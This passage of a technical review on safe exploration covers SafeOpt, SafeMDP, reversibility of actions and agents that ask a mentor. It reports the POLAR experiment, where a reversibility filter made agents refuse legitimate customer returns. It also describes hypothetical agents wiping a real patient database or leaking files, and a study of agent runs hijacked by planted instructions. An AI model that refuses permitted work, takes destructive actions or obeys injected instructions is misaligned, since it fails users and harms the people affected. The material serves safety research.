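An agent that manages files may have to decide whether a proposed command is safe to run. Suppose the mentor has approved `rm -r build/*`, which on a Linux computer deletes the contents of a folder called "build" that usually holds temporary files. The next command is `rm -r build /*`. The extra space makes it delete the folder and then everything else on the computer that the agent has permission to delete. If distance is the number of changed characters, no other command is closer to the approved one, and an agent that relies on this distance may reuse the approval.

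An encoding that lists the files each command would delete puts the two commands far apart. The agent can produce this list without deleting anything, so the reply of Plaut and colleagues works well here. But the encoding needs more detail. If "build" is a link to a folder that a whole team shares, the first command deletes the team's files, even though its text is the same as before. The encoding also needs to include whether anyone has a backup of those files, which may not be recorded anywhere on the computer.

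A similar problem arises when a test differs from real use in one detail. Suppose an agent practises on a copy of a hospital's patient database, and the mentor's advice for corrupted records is to wipe the database and start again. This is harmless on the copy, but on the real system it could destroy the only records of a patient's allergies. The agent may see 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each system, and the only one that differs is whether the database is real.

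If every fact counts equally, the copy is at distance 1 from the real system and also at distance 1 from another copy whose login page has a different logo. An agent that treats both differences as unimportant may wipe the real database, and one that treats both as important will ask about every logo. Someone could give the crucial fact a hundred times as much weight, but only if she already knows it is crucial. Designers of a realistic test may also hide this fact from the agent. The copy and the real system then have the same encoding, so the right side of the formula is zero for any L, even though what is safe differs between them.

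### Why some such assumption is necessary

An agent that can ask a mentor for help still needs smoothness or a substitute for it. Plaut and colleagues proved that without local generalization or such a substitute, avoiding catastrophe is impossible, even if the mentor follows a fairly simple kind of policy and no adversary can choose the agent's situations precisely. Any departure from the mentor's action could then be fatal, so the agent must make no mistakes at all, and it can't achieve this while asking only occasionally.

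Suppose, for example, that an agent meets a million situations, represented by numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mentor takes the same action in all of them except the roughly 100 that fall in an unknown range of width 0.0001, where the mentor takes a different action. If the agent asks the mentor 1,000 questions, the chance that any of them concerns a situation in this range is at most about 10 percent. If none does, the agent never learns that the range exists and takes the usual action there. If every wrong action is fatal, the agent therefore has about a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

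Local generalization with L = 1 rules out a range this narrow and this deadly. Every situation in a range this narrow is within 0.00005 of one where the usual action is correct, so each mistake adds at most 0.00005 to the chance of catastrophe. About 100 mistakes then add at most half a percentage point in total.

Plaut and colleagues mention Bayesian inference as a possible alternative to local generalization. The agent would start with a range of hypotheses about how the world works and update their probabilities as it learns. Its designers would no longer have to say which situations are similar, but they would have to provide a set of hypotheses broad enough to include the true world or a close approximation to it. The calculations would also have to be feasible.

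## The number of trials needed as choices multiply

Smoothness lets an algorithm use one reading to certify nearby settings as safe. With a single dial, those settings lie on either side of the reading, and a few trials cover the range. Each further dial adds new directions to explore. A grid with ten values per dial has 100 points for two dials, 10,000 for four and 10²⁰ for twenty. At one trial per second, testing all 10²⁰ points would take about three trillion years.

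An algorithm that certifies nearby points as safe does not have to visit every point, but each certificate covers a smaller share of the range as dials are added. Suppose every dial runs from 0 to 1, and a reading at the centre certifies everything within a distance of 0.2.

| Dials | Grid points | Share of the range that one reading certifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 in 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 in 8 |
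| 4 | 10,000 | 1 in 127 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | About 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵ |

The share shrinks because distance adds up across dials. If a reading certifies settings within a distance of 0.4, an engineer can turn one dial by 0.4 or all twenty by only 0.09 each.

Crossing the range still takes few trials if the direction is known in advance. The longest diagonal of the twenty-dial range is about 4.5, so steps of 0.4 would cross it in 12 trials. SafeOpt doesn't have this information, so it tests the edge of its safe set wherever a good reading might expand it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) found that this slows optimization, and more so with two settings than with one. A two-dimensional safe set has more boundary points that are irrelevant to the optimum, and SafeOpt tests those too.

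For a general learning agent, choices also multiply over time. Twenty decisions in a row, with ten options each, make 10²⁰ possible plans.

### Why SafeOpt needs a finite list

In every round, SafeOpt has to update its bounds for every candidate and check whether trying each safe candidate could show that others are safe. The 2015 drone experiment had 10,000 candidates for two gains, and would have had 100 million for four gains at the same resolution. Just storing the bounds for the twenty-dial grid would take more than a billion terabytes.

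The theory depends on the list too, because the proof that exploration ends works only for a finite number of candidates.

A user can shorten the list by picking candidates at random, but the candidates may be too far apart for a test of one to show that another is safe. Among a million random settings of twenty dials, fewer than 1 in 3,000 have another within 0.4.

Stenger and colleagues found in their September 2026 review that few hardware experiments with Bayesian optimization of any kind tune ten or more parameters. Research on high-dimensional Bayesian optimization typically involves more than 100 parameters, but in simulation.

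### Searching along lines

One of the safe-exploration papers in the review, *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* by Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, went well beyond ten parameters. It introduced LineBO, which picks a direction, for example at random, and draws a line in that direction through the best setting found so far. LineBO then looks for the best point on the line and repeats the process from there. The safe version uses SafeOpt to search each line. Even the longest line through the twenty-dial range has only about 45 points at a spacing of 0.1. All the lines share one Gaussian process, so readings from one line also improve predictions on the next.

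Each line search keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee, under the same assumptions, but LineBO may fail to reach settings that SafeOpt would reach. Suppose the safe settings form a U, the search starts at the tip of one arm, and the best setting is at the tip of the other. A straight line between the tips crosses unsafe settings. If performance drops on the way down the first arm, LineBO keeps returning to the tip, because every new line starts from the best setting so far. SafeOpt would explore around the bend. Kirschner and colleagues think this limitation may not matter much in practice, particularly if there are no unsafe settings close to the optimum.

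They also proved how fast LineBO converges when there are no safety constraints. After K lines in random directions, the limit on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to

(1/K)^(2/(d_e − 1)),

apart from the error allowed in each line search. The effective dimension, d_e, is the number of independent directions in which the function changes at all. Halving this limit takes four times as many lines if d_e is 5, and 1,024 times as many if d_e is 21. A machine may have 300 dials, but if its output depends on only five combinations of them, the rate for five applies, and the engineer does not need to know which five. Near a single smooth peak, progress is faster. The number of trials needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly with the cube of the number of dials, so going from two dials to twenty takes about 1,000 times as many.

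The team tested LineBO on the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which accelerates electrons to produce X-ray pulses. Experts picked between 5 and 40 of its hundreds of settings for LineBO to tune. After 600 trials, which took about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was already higher than with the experts' previous settings. The safe version of LineBO kept the pulse energy above its required minimum.

The result for 40 settings comes from a single run. Some settings can also make the machine lose electrons, a hazard the operators had named, and these losses must stay below a limit. The monitors that measure them were unavailable, so the experiment tested only the requirement for a minimum level of performance. The laser also suits this approach because a reading takes less than a second. On a mobile network where each trial takes a day, 600 trials would take 20 months.

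*BOIDS* (2024), which develops a newer line-based method, judges that LineBO has strong theory but is not competitive in practice with recent high-dimensional methods. It suggests that this is because LineBO uses random directions and few candidates on each line.

### Learning from the whole trajectory

SafeOpt receives a few numbers at the end of each trial, but a robot passes through hundreds of states during the trial. A state describes the robot at one moment, for example by its position and speed. *GoSafe*, the algorithm with backup policies, uses these states to cross unsafe gaps, but it has to search a grid of states as well as settings, which becomes difficult with more than three state variables.

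*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removed the grid of states. Its algorithm explores as SafeOpt does and records every state the robot passes through on a safe trial. A controller setting that once took the robot safely onwards from a state can do so again, however the robot got there, so each recorded state comes with a backup setting. At 250 measurements per second, a ten-second trial yields 2,500 such states.

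Once the algorithm has finished exploring around the seed, it tries settings that it has not certified and watches the robot throughout. It lets the trial continue from state x only if some recorded state x_s, with backup setting a_s, satisfies

l(a_s) ≥ L·(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ)

for every constraint. Here l(a_s) is the lower bound on the backup's safety margin, L limits how fast the margin changes between states, and Ξ is the farthest the robot can move before the next measurement. With a margin of 0.5, an L of 1 and a Ξ of 0.1, the robot must stay within 0.4 of a recorded state. Otherwise the backup takes over. If a trial ends without a backup, its setting is safe and becomes a new starting point.

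Like SafeOpt, GoSafeOpt guarantees with high probability that every trial is safe. It can also find the best setting when that setting lies in a separate safe region, which SafeOpt cannot. But the user must be able to measure the full state, interrupt a trial and supply a correct value for Ξ. Each constraint must also apply to every moment separately, as a minimum distance from a wall does. A limit on total cost does not qualify, because two parts of a trial can each stay within the limit and still exceed it together.

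Sukhija and colleagues call these systems high-dimensional because they have six or seven state variables. GoSafeOpt tuned only two or four settings in simulation and three on a real robot arm, and it still chose them from a finite list. In three runs of 50 trials, the arm never violated its constraint, and GoSafeOpt found a better controller than a variant of SafeOpt designed for more parameters. In the first simulated task, an average of 99.9 percent of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100 percent of SafeOpt's.

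### Dropping the grid

LoSBO's safety proof uses only distances, so it needs no grid. Each reading certifies a ball around the tested setting as safe, so after 20 trials a computer has to store only 20 centres and radii. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* builds on this with LoS-GP-UCB, which maximizes the upper confidence bound inside the certified region without a list of candidates.

LoS-GP-UCB keeps the deterministic safety guarantee but, like LoSBO, has not been proven to find nearly the best reachable choice. The researchers recommend it for "moderately high-dimensional" problems. Removing the grid makes the calculations manageable, but each ball still covers the same tiny share of the range as in the table above.

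### Structure instead of few dimensions

These counts are often too pessimistic because they treat every direction as equally important. In the 2015 film experiment, 20 numbers described each film, but the algorithm had at most 1,682 films to consider. If each of twenty dials contributes separately to the safety margin, an engineer can learn about them one at a time, with about 200 readings instead of 10²⁰.

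A linear safety function is simpler still, because it has only one unknown weight per dial. With twenty dials, twenty readings in independent directions determine the weights, apart from measurement noise, and the weights give the margin at every setting, however far from those tested. Amani and colleagues proved that their algorithm works with a linear constraint if the seed contains at least as many independent safe choices as there are dimensions, and they conclude that safe learning is easy when the constraint is simple.

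More flexible constraints require larger seeds. For a polynomial of degree p in d dimensions, the proof requires (d + p)!/(d!·p!) suitable choices. For the kind of kernel used on the dial, it requires on the order of (d + log(T/ε))^d, where T is the number of rounds and ε is the required safety slack. The last column below uses 500 rounds and a slack of 0.01, and omits a constant factor.

| Dimensions | Linear constraint | Quadratic constraint | Kernel used on the dial |
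|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | About 160 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | About 48,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 231 | About 6 × 10²⁹ |

These requirements come from one proof, and another method might need less. In two-dimensional simulations, though, the algorithm performed poorly when the seed was too small and beat versions of SafeOpt when the seed was large enough. The seed must also be wide. For a linear constraint, halving the seed's width roughly quadruples the number of random trials needed before the guarantee applies.

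A wrong assumption about structure can do more damage than a slightly wrong slope limit, because it affects distant settings as well as near ones. The first two margin readings were 0.5 at setting 0 and 0.7 at setting 0.4, each off by at most 0.1. If the margin were linear, it would be at least 0.6 at every setting above 0.4, even with the worst possible errors. An algorithm that assumed linearity would therefore certify the whole dial as safe, including the stretch from 1.2 to 1.5 that breaks the machine.

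LineBO can benefit from a low effective dimension even when that dimension isn't specified in advance, because a badly chosen direction only wastes trials. An algorithm that uses structure to certify settings needs that structure specified beforehand. For machines, people often supply this information, as when experts chose 40 of the laser's settings. An agent's designers could similarly restrict it to a short list of actions, but it could then do fewer kinds of tasks.

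Suppose instead that an agent sees 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each situation, which allows about 10³⁰¹ different situations. If each fact raised or lowered the safety margin by a fixed amount, the agent would have to learn only about 1,000 weights. But facts also matter in combination. An agent that can only read private files may be harmless, and so may one that can only send email, but an agent that can do both can leak the files. Allowing for every pair of facts adds 499,500 weights, and allowing for every group of three adds about 166 million more. The designers would have to know how large a group to allow for, and whether the same weights hold in the agent's next task.

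The agent also needs safe trials in which the important facts vary. In the hospital example, if every action in the seed takes place on a copy of the database, the fact indicating a real database is 0 in every reading, so its weight has no effect on the results. The agent could run a million trials on copies, fit all the other weights perfectly, and still have no estimate of how using a real database changes the results. Someone would first have to supply an action already known to be safe on a real database.

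## Actions that cannot be undone

SafeOpt assumes that each trial begins where the last one began. Sui and colleagues state that they consider only problems in which decisions "do not cause state transitions". This assumption is reasonable when an engineer can put a drone back on its mark after a poor flight, or when an agent practises on a copy of a database that can be replaced after a mistake. An agent that wipes the real database violates the assumption, because the database is still missing when the agent makes its next decision.

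### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

An action is irreversible if no later actions can return the system to its previous state. Such an action can trap the agent, and then only a reset from outside can help, as when an engineer picks up a fallen robot or a simulator reloads a saved state.

Baking a loaf irreversibly changes the dough but harms nobody, whereas a painful stimulation pattern makes a patient suffer even though it may leave her body unchanged. A rule against irreversible actions would forbid the baking and allow the pain. SafeOpt's threshold would do the opposite, because it limits how bad a single trial can be and doesn't account for the trial's lasting effects. An agent that takes many actions in a row needs both a limit on the harm from each action and a safeguard against irreversible ones.

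*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured how much learning agents depend on resets. In one test, a simulated robot arm learned to move an object to a target on a table, but it could not retrieve the object if it fell off. As the researchers moved the target closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 percent. This never happened with an arm that learned with regular resets. It also never happened with an arm without resets when the researchers added a shelf within reach just below the edge, although the object left the table just as often. The failures therefore came from the arm's inability to retrieve the object, not from the difficulty of the task.

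Agents can also learn to use an undo function if they have one. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a method that rolls back bad moves, which cut catastrophic failures by over 99 percent in two benchmark environments. The paper leaves real-world equivalents to future work, and there may be none outside a simulator. Guarantees for a single run without resets exist for agents that can ask a mentor, but an agent without a mentor has to stay in states from which it can return.

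### Staying where a return is likely

A novice learning to fly a model helicopter keeps it so low that it will land safely if she switches it off, and a careful skier avoids a valley that has no lift. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) makes this kind of caution a constraint on learning agents. It assumes that the agent may be recalled at a random time, for example because fuel is running low. An exploration policy counts as safe if the agent can then return to its home state with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.98.

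Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works with the chosen probability across all the worlds the agent considers possible, because the agent may know that a way home exists without knowing which one it is. Suppose a walker can leave a valley by either of two bridges, and she knows that exactly one will hold her weight but not which. A safe route exists, but whichever bridge she picks has only an even chance of holding. Designers also can't simply list the safe places and actions, because the safety of an action depends on the policy that uses it. An action with a small risk may be acceptable once but almost certainly fatal if the agent keeps repeating it.

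There may be no policy that explores and also meets this condition. Sui and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of dealing with the more general problem, along with more complex algorithms and no guarantee of convergence. Even finding out whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although it also rules out some safe policies.

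"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" tests its method on a simulated rover, using terrain data from a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5, so it could enter many places that it could not leave. At a safety level of 1, it could not explore safely because it could never be completely sure of the heights ahead. At 0.98, it gained more than twice as much information about the terrain in 15,000 steps as an explorer with no safety constraint, which soon got stuck in a crater. At 0.70, which accepts a 30 percent chance that the rover never gets home, it gained about 11 times as much.

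### Safe, reachable and returnable

SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extends SafeOpt to an agent that moves from state to state. Each state has an unknown safety value that must not fall below h. SafeMDP lets the agent enter a new state s only if s passes three tests:

- It is safe. SafeOpt's rule certifies s from a state that the agent may already enter.
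- It is reachable. A single move leads to s from a state that the agent may already enter.
- It is returnable. A path leads from s back to those states, and every state on the path passes the safety test.

In each round, SafeMDP picks the most uncertain state that passes these tests and could expand the safe set. The agent takes the shortest safe path there and takes a reading. The seed must also meet a new condition, that the agent can get from any seed state to any other without leaving the seed. A seed with a single state meets this condition if the agent can stay put there.

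Suppose a rover is in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. It can move one cell at a time in either direction, except that it cannot climb back up a ledge from cell 4 to cell 3. The safety margin must stay at or above 0. It changes by at most 0.3 between neighboring cells, and each reading is off by at most 0.1. The seed is cell 1.

The reading in cell 1 is 0.5, so the true margin there is at least 0.4. This certifies cell 2, where the margin must be at least 0.1, but not cell 3. The rover can move to cell 2 and back, so it goes there and reads 0.6, which certifies cell 3. In cell 3 it reads 0.7, so the margin there is at least 0.6, which certifies both remaining cells.

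| Cells | Margin certified as safe? | Can the rover get there? | Can it get back to cell 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes, at least 0.3 | Yes, by dropping off the ledge | No |
| 5 | Yes, at least 0 | Only through cell 4 | No |

SafeMDP stops at cell 3. An algorithm that checked only the margin would send the rover over the ledge.

Now suppose a ramp leads from cell 5 back to cell 1. The rover may then drop into cell 4, because it can return through cell 5. But if the reading in cell 3 had been 0.6 instead of 0.7, SafeMDP would have certified cell 4 but not cell 5. The rover would then have had to stay above the ledge, because SafeMDP must certify the way out before the rover enters cell 4.

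Without the ramp, a rover in cell 4 or 5 would have no safe way back, though it might remain there unharmed. In their survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) nevertheless class such states as unsafe. This classification is sensible when the agent knows little about what lies beyond the ledge, but it also rules out harmless one-way steps.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores every state it can safely reach and return from, up to the chosen accuracy. Their proof makes the same assumptions about smoothness and noise as SafeOpt's.

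Another test of SafeMDP used a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 to be cautious. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the ground the rover could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

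Removing either kind of protection led to failure. Without the return test, the rover never tried to climb a steep slope, but it quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With the return test but no safety test, it treated every slope as passable, went over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The successful run lacked the theorem's full guarantee, however, because the team used narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires. The team also had to tune the model to the terrain to get both safety and useful exploration.

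SafeMDP's most demanding assumption is that the agent knows exactly where every action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe. In the corridor, the rover knew about the ledge before it started. If it had wrongly believed that it could climb back up, cell 4 would have passed all three tests and the rover would have been stuck. A software agent often does not know what a command will change until it runs the command. Moldovan and Abbeel's method allows uncertainty about where actions lead, but its probabilities are only as accurate as the beliefs the designers give the agent.

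### Recovering without retracing every step

An agent doesn't always need to retrace its steps to recover. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane recovers by returning to the middle at a reasonable speed, further down the road. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) certifies this kind of recovery with a Lyapunov function, v(x). Like a height measured from the goal, v(x) is zero there and positive everywhere else.

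Suppose that under a given controller, every state with a height of at most c leads to a state with a lower height. The height then keeps falling, so the system never leaves this set of states and eventually reaches the goal. Engineers call such a set a region of attraction. For example, if the height is the squared distance from the goal and the controller halves the distance at each step, the height falls to a quarter of its value each time.

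The algorithm begins with a controller that works in a small region and a rough model of how the system moves. A Gaussian process estimates the model's errors. The algorithm certifies a region only if v falls at every step even under a pessimistic estimate of where the system will go next. It then tries actions it is uncertain about, as long as they keep the system inside the region, and the controller takes over at the boundary. Each measurement improves the model, so the algorithm can find a better controller and certify a larger region. In a simulation, it learned to balance a pendulum whose motor was too weak to stop it from falling once it tilted past a certain angle, and the pendulum never fell.

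Unlike SafeMDP, this agent learns how its actions change the system, but its designers must supply a working initial controller, limits on how sharply the system's behaviour can change, and a Lyapunov function. A mechanical system's energy is often a good candidate for this function. It is much harder to think of a single number that would fall at every step as an agent repairs a half-finished database migration or regains a customer's trust.

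An agent also has to recognize a trap while it can still avoid it. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a monitor to predict when a cube would slide off a table. Given one doomed state and one recoverable state, the monitor ranked them correctly at least about 98 percent of the time in all but the easiest setting. But when the cube started near the edge and was already sliding, 95 percent of runs still ended in a fall. A monitor with perfect knowledge did no better, because the arm could not reach around the cube to stop it.

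### Every action leaves a trace

Strictly speaking, the rover could not return to exactly the same state even from cell 2. When it gets back to cell 1, its battery is slightly emptier, its wheels are slightly more worn, and there are tracks on the ground. Staying put would also drain the battery. Sunstein (2010) raises the general objection in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time passes. If safe exploration required exact reversibility, it would forbid every action, even staying put.

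One could require an agent to be able to recover only what matters. SafeMDP already works this way, because its description of a state includes the rover's position but not its battery charge or the tracks it leaves. But someone has to decide what to leave out, and that decision can be wrong. If the battery cannot be recharged, a long enough series of moves will strand the rover, even if each move is reversible in terms of position.

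According to Sunstein, people who call a loss irreversible may mean either that it removes options they might want later or that the lost thing was distinctive or even unique. An agent that deletes the only recording of a dead parent's voice may leave the family with all its practical options, so a test based on future options could miss the loss.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes comparing the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, and penalizing the agent more as it loses more of them. A simpler test, which checks only whether the agent can get back to its starting state, ignores the size of the damage. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't restore the starting state, so the test gives it no further reason to spare the other vases. Comparing reachable states reduces the need to specify each kind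 of damage, but the designers still choose how to describe a state. If the description leaves out who knows a secret, revealing the secret does not reduce the number of reachable states.

The cost of undoing an action matters too. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, ask whether an agent can undo an action within a budget. In their example, an agent shops online, and every action costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. Undoing an order after delivery costs at least 12, because the agent has to return the item, search for it and add it to the cart again. This cost has no upper limit, because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action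 if the cost of undoing it has no acceptable upper limit.

Whether an order can be reversed within a fixed budget depends on what the user wants the agent to recover. A shopper who regrets an order usually wants her money back and doesn't care whether the item is in her cart again. If getting rid of the order is enough, the cost in this example is never more than 10.

### Sorting an agent's tool calls

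Software agents act through tools, such as functions that edit a file, send an email or issue a refund. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi sort calls to these tools into five classes before the agent makes them. They rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Tools |
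|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call has no outside effect | Act | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | No recovery or adequate compensation is possible | Never act alone | 115 |

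Any tool without a rating counts as R4 unless a trusted description of it supports a lower class. The class can also depend on the call, since the same database tool may read a record or delete it. Once an agent has read data, any call that could send data outside counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

Waghmare and Sufi applied these rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two public benchmarks. Some runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 runs where such an attack succeeded, they could identify the action responsible. Their rules would have paused the agent before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule of pausing before anything other than a read would have caught 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the agent would have paused for approval about 1,900 times under either rule, or roughly 1.6 times per run.

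The other 11 attacks depended on counting a web page visit as a possible leak, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. If web visits count as ordinary reads, the result drops back to 18. The recordings also can't show whether a person would have refused the request.

The ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of them with AI assistance and settled on a class for 148, but only 75 of those classes matched the original. He agreed with one of the 31 R1 ratings and moved the other 30 tools to higher classes. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

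*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that looks for a way to undo each tool call before the agent makes it. For every tool that changes something, people first list which other tools could reverse its effect and what would be lost. An exact reversal scores up to 1, and a reversal with some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less. A call that uses something up permanently or has an effect outside the system scores 0. If undoing a call takes several steps, the call gets the lowest score among them. The system refuses any call that scores below 0.80.

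Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models as customer service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with 150 runs for each pairing of model and company. The average score for completing tasks improved in only 8 of the 18 pairings. With the airline, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR often stopped agents there from processing returns and exchanges, although customers may legitimately ask for both.

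Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model and the airline, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of reversal except exact ones. The airline's tools had no exact reversals, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full system. Task scores don't measure how much harm a system prevents, and nobody labelled the refused calls as harmful or harmless. The experiment therefore shows that refusing irreversible calls can block useful work, but not that it makes agents safer.

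### Why a backup cannot recall a message

Waghmare and Sufi argue that an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A backup provides the record, but it doesn't give the agent that authority or keep the change from reaching outsiders.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, another person changed the file later, and the agent then undid its edit by restoring the saved copy. This erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions instead kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone else to resolve.

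Restoring files cannot undo a leak. A backup can recover a customer list that an agent has deleted, but if the agent emails the list to a stranger, restoring the owner's files does nothing to the stranger's copy. Deleting the message may remove it from a server, but not from a download, a screenshot or the memory of someone who has read it. A sandbox prevents such leaks only while it keeps the agent's messages inside.

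If an agent reveals a password, the account holder can prevent harm by changing it before anyone uses it. If the agent reveals a patient's diagnosis, the hospital can apologize and pay damages, but it can't make the leaked information out of date, because the patient's medical history stays the same.

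## Asking a mentor instead of trying

Hospital staff did not have to cause a leak to learn that an agent should not email a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, and an agent that asks them can avoid the leak too. A mentor can replace two things that SafeOpt needs, the safe seed and the safety readings. The mentor can supply a safe action in each new situation, and the agent can learn from the mentor's answers.

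However, if the agent asks about every action, the mentor might as well do the job. The question is whether an agent can ask less and less often and still be about as safe as its mentor.

### A game with hidden payoffs

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues model the problem as T rounds. In round t, the agent sees a situation s_t and either picks an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action, π(s_t), and takes it. The payoff of an action a, μ_t(s_t, a), is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The agent never sees these payoffs.

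The chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe is the product of the payoffs in all rounds. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

∏ μ_t(s_t, π(s_t)) − ∏ μ_t(s_t, a_t).

If the mentor would get through the run with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.97, the regret is 0.02. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to shrink towards zero as T grows.

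Most online learning theory requires only that the average regret per round shrink towards zero. That requirement is too weak here, because an agent that adds a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds has low average regret but will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

### Why a few questions are not enough

The agent also needs local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. But Plaut and colleagues proved that this is not enough if the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds. For any long run, there is then a problem in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent almost certainly does. This is true even if the agent knows L, the limit in the local generalization assumption, or knows every situation in advance.

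In the construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is safe throughout. The other action is safe at both ends of the section, but its chance of catastrophe rises steadily to L/(2f) in the middle. This chance changes by at most L per unit of distance, so local generalization holds. Since both actions are safe where two sections meet, an answer in one section gives no information about which action is safe in the next.

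Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 100 questions in a million rounds. The proof uses about 10,000 sections, the square root of the number of questions times the number of rounds. The agent can ask about at most 100 of them, so it has to guess in the other 9,900 and takes the wrong action in about 495,000 rounds. Each wrong action has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but with so many of them, the agent's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

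This works only if the number of sections is neither too small nor too large. With 100 sections, the agent could ask about every one. With a million, wrong actions would be so close to safe that an agent that was wrong in every round would still have about a 78 percent chance of staying safe. Asking more questions only delays the problem, because the total risk in this construction grows with √(T/k), where k is the number of questions. The risk therefore grows without limit unless the agent keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds.

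### A mentor whose policy can be learned

The agent fails because the mentor's answers follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn.

One measure of a policy class's simplicity is its VC dimension. When there are two actions, this is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every possible combination of actions. For example, suppose that every policy in the class takes action A below some cutoff and action B above it. The class allows either action in a single situation, but no policy takes B in the lower of two situations and A in the higher, so the VC dimension is 1. In the construction above, every combination of actions across the sections is possible, so the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

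A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are at least partly random. An adversary who can choose each situation exactly may be able to keep picking points close to the cutoff, where the agent can be wrong every time. Against such an adversary, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner.

### Follow the policy, but check for familiarity

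The agent starts with a list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each policy the same weight. In the version of the algorithm in their later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues have it do the following in each round:

1. Propose an action. Each candidate policy votes for an action, and the chance of proposing an action is its share of the total weight.
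2. Find the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If it is farther away than a threshold ε, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the answer.
3. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor as a spot check. Multiply the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer by about 0.37.

In step 2, a case counts only if its action is the same as the proposed one. If the agent proposes to delete a folder, a very similar case in which the mentor kept the folder does not make the proposal familiar.

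The safety proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the loss from each. The agent learns the mentor's policy from the spot checks, which limits the number of mistakes. The familiarity check limits the loss from each mistake to Lε, because the agent never uses an answer from more than ε away.

Plaut and colleagues make spot checks in about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) rounds and set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out logarithms and factors for the complexity of the class, the number of mistakes is then of order T^(1/(2n+2)), and the regret is at most of order

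L · T^(−1/(n+1)) · T^(1/(2n+2)) = L · T^(−1/(2n+2)).

In two dimensions, for example, a run of a million rounds has a spot check in one round out of ten and a threshold of 0.01. The agent makes on the order of ten mistakes, and each adds at most 0.01·L to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 0.1·L. In a run of a trillion rounds, the agent makes on the order of 100 mistakes, but each adds at most 0.0001·L, so the total is at most about 0.01·L.

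A longer run has a lower total risk because it allows the agent to ask more questions. The agent sets its threshold for the whole run before it starts, so it can be stricter from the first round.

### How many steps the guarantee needs

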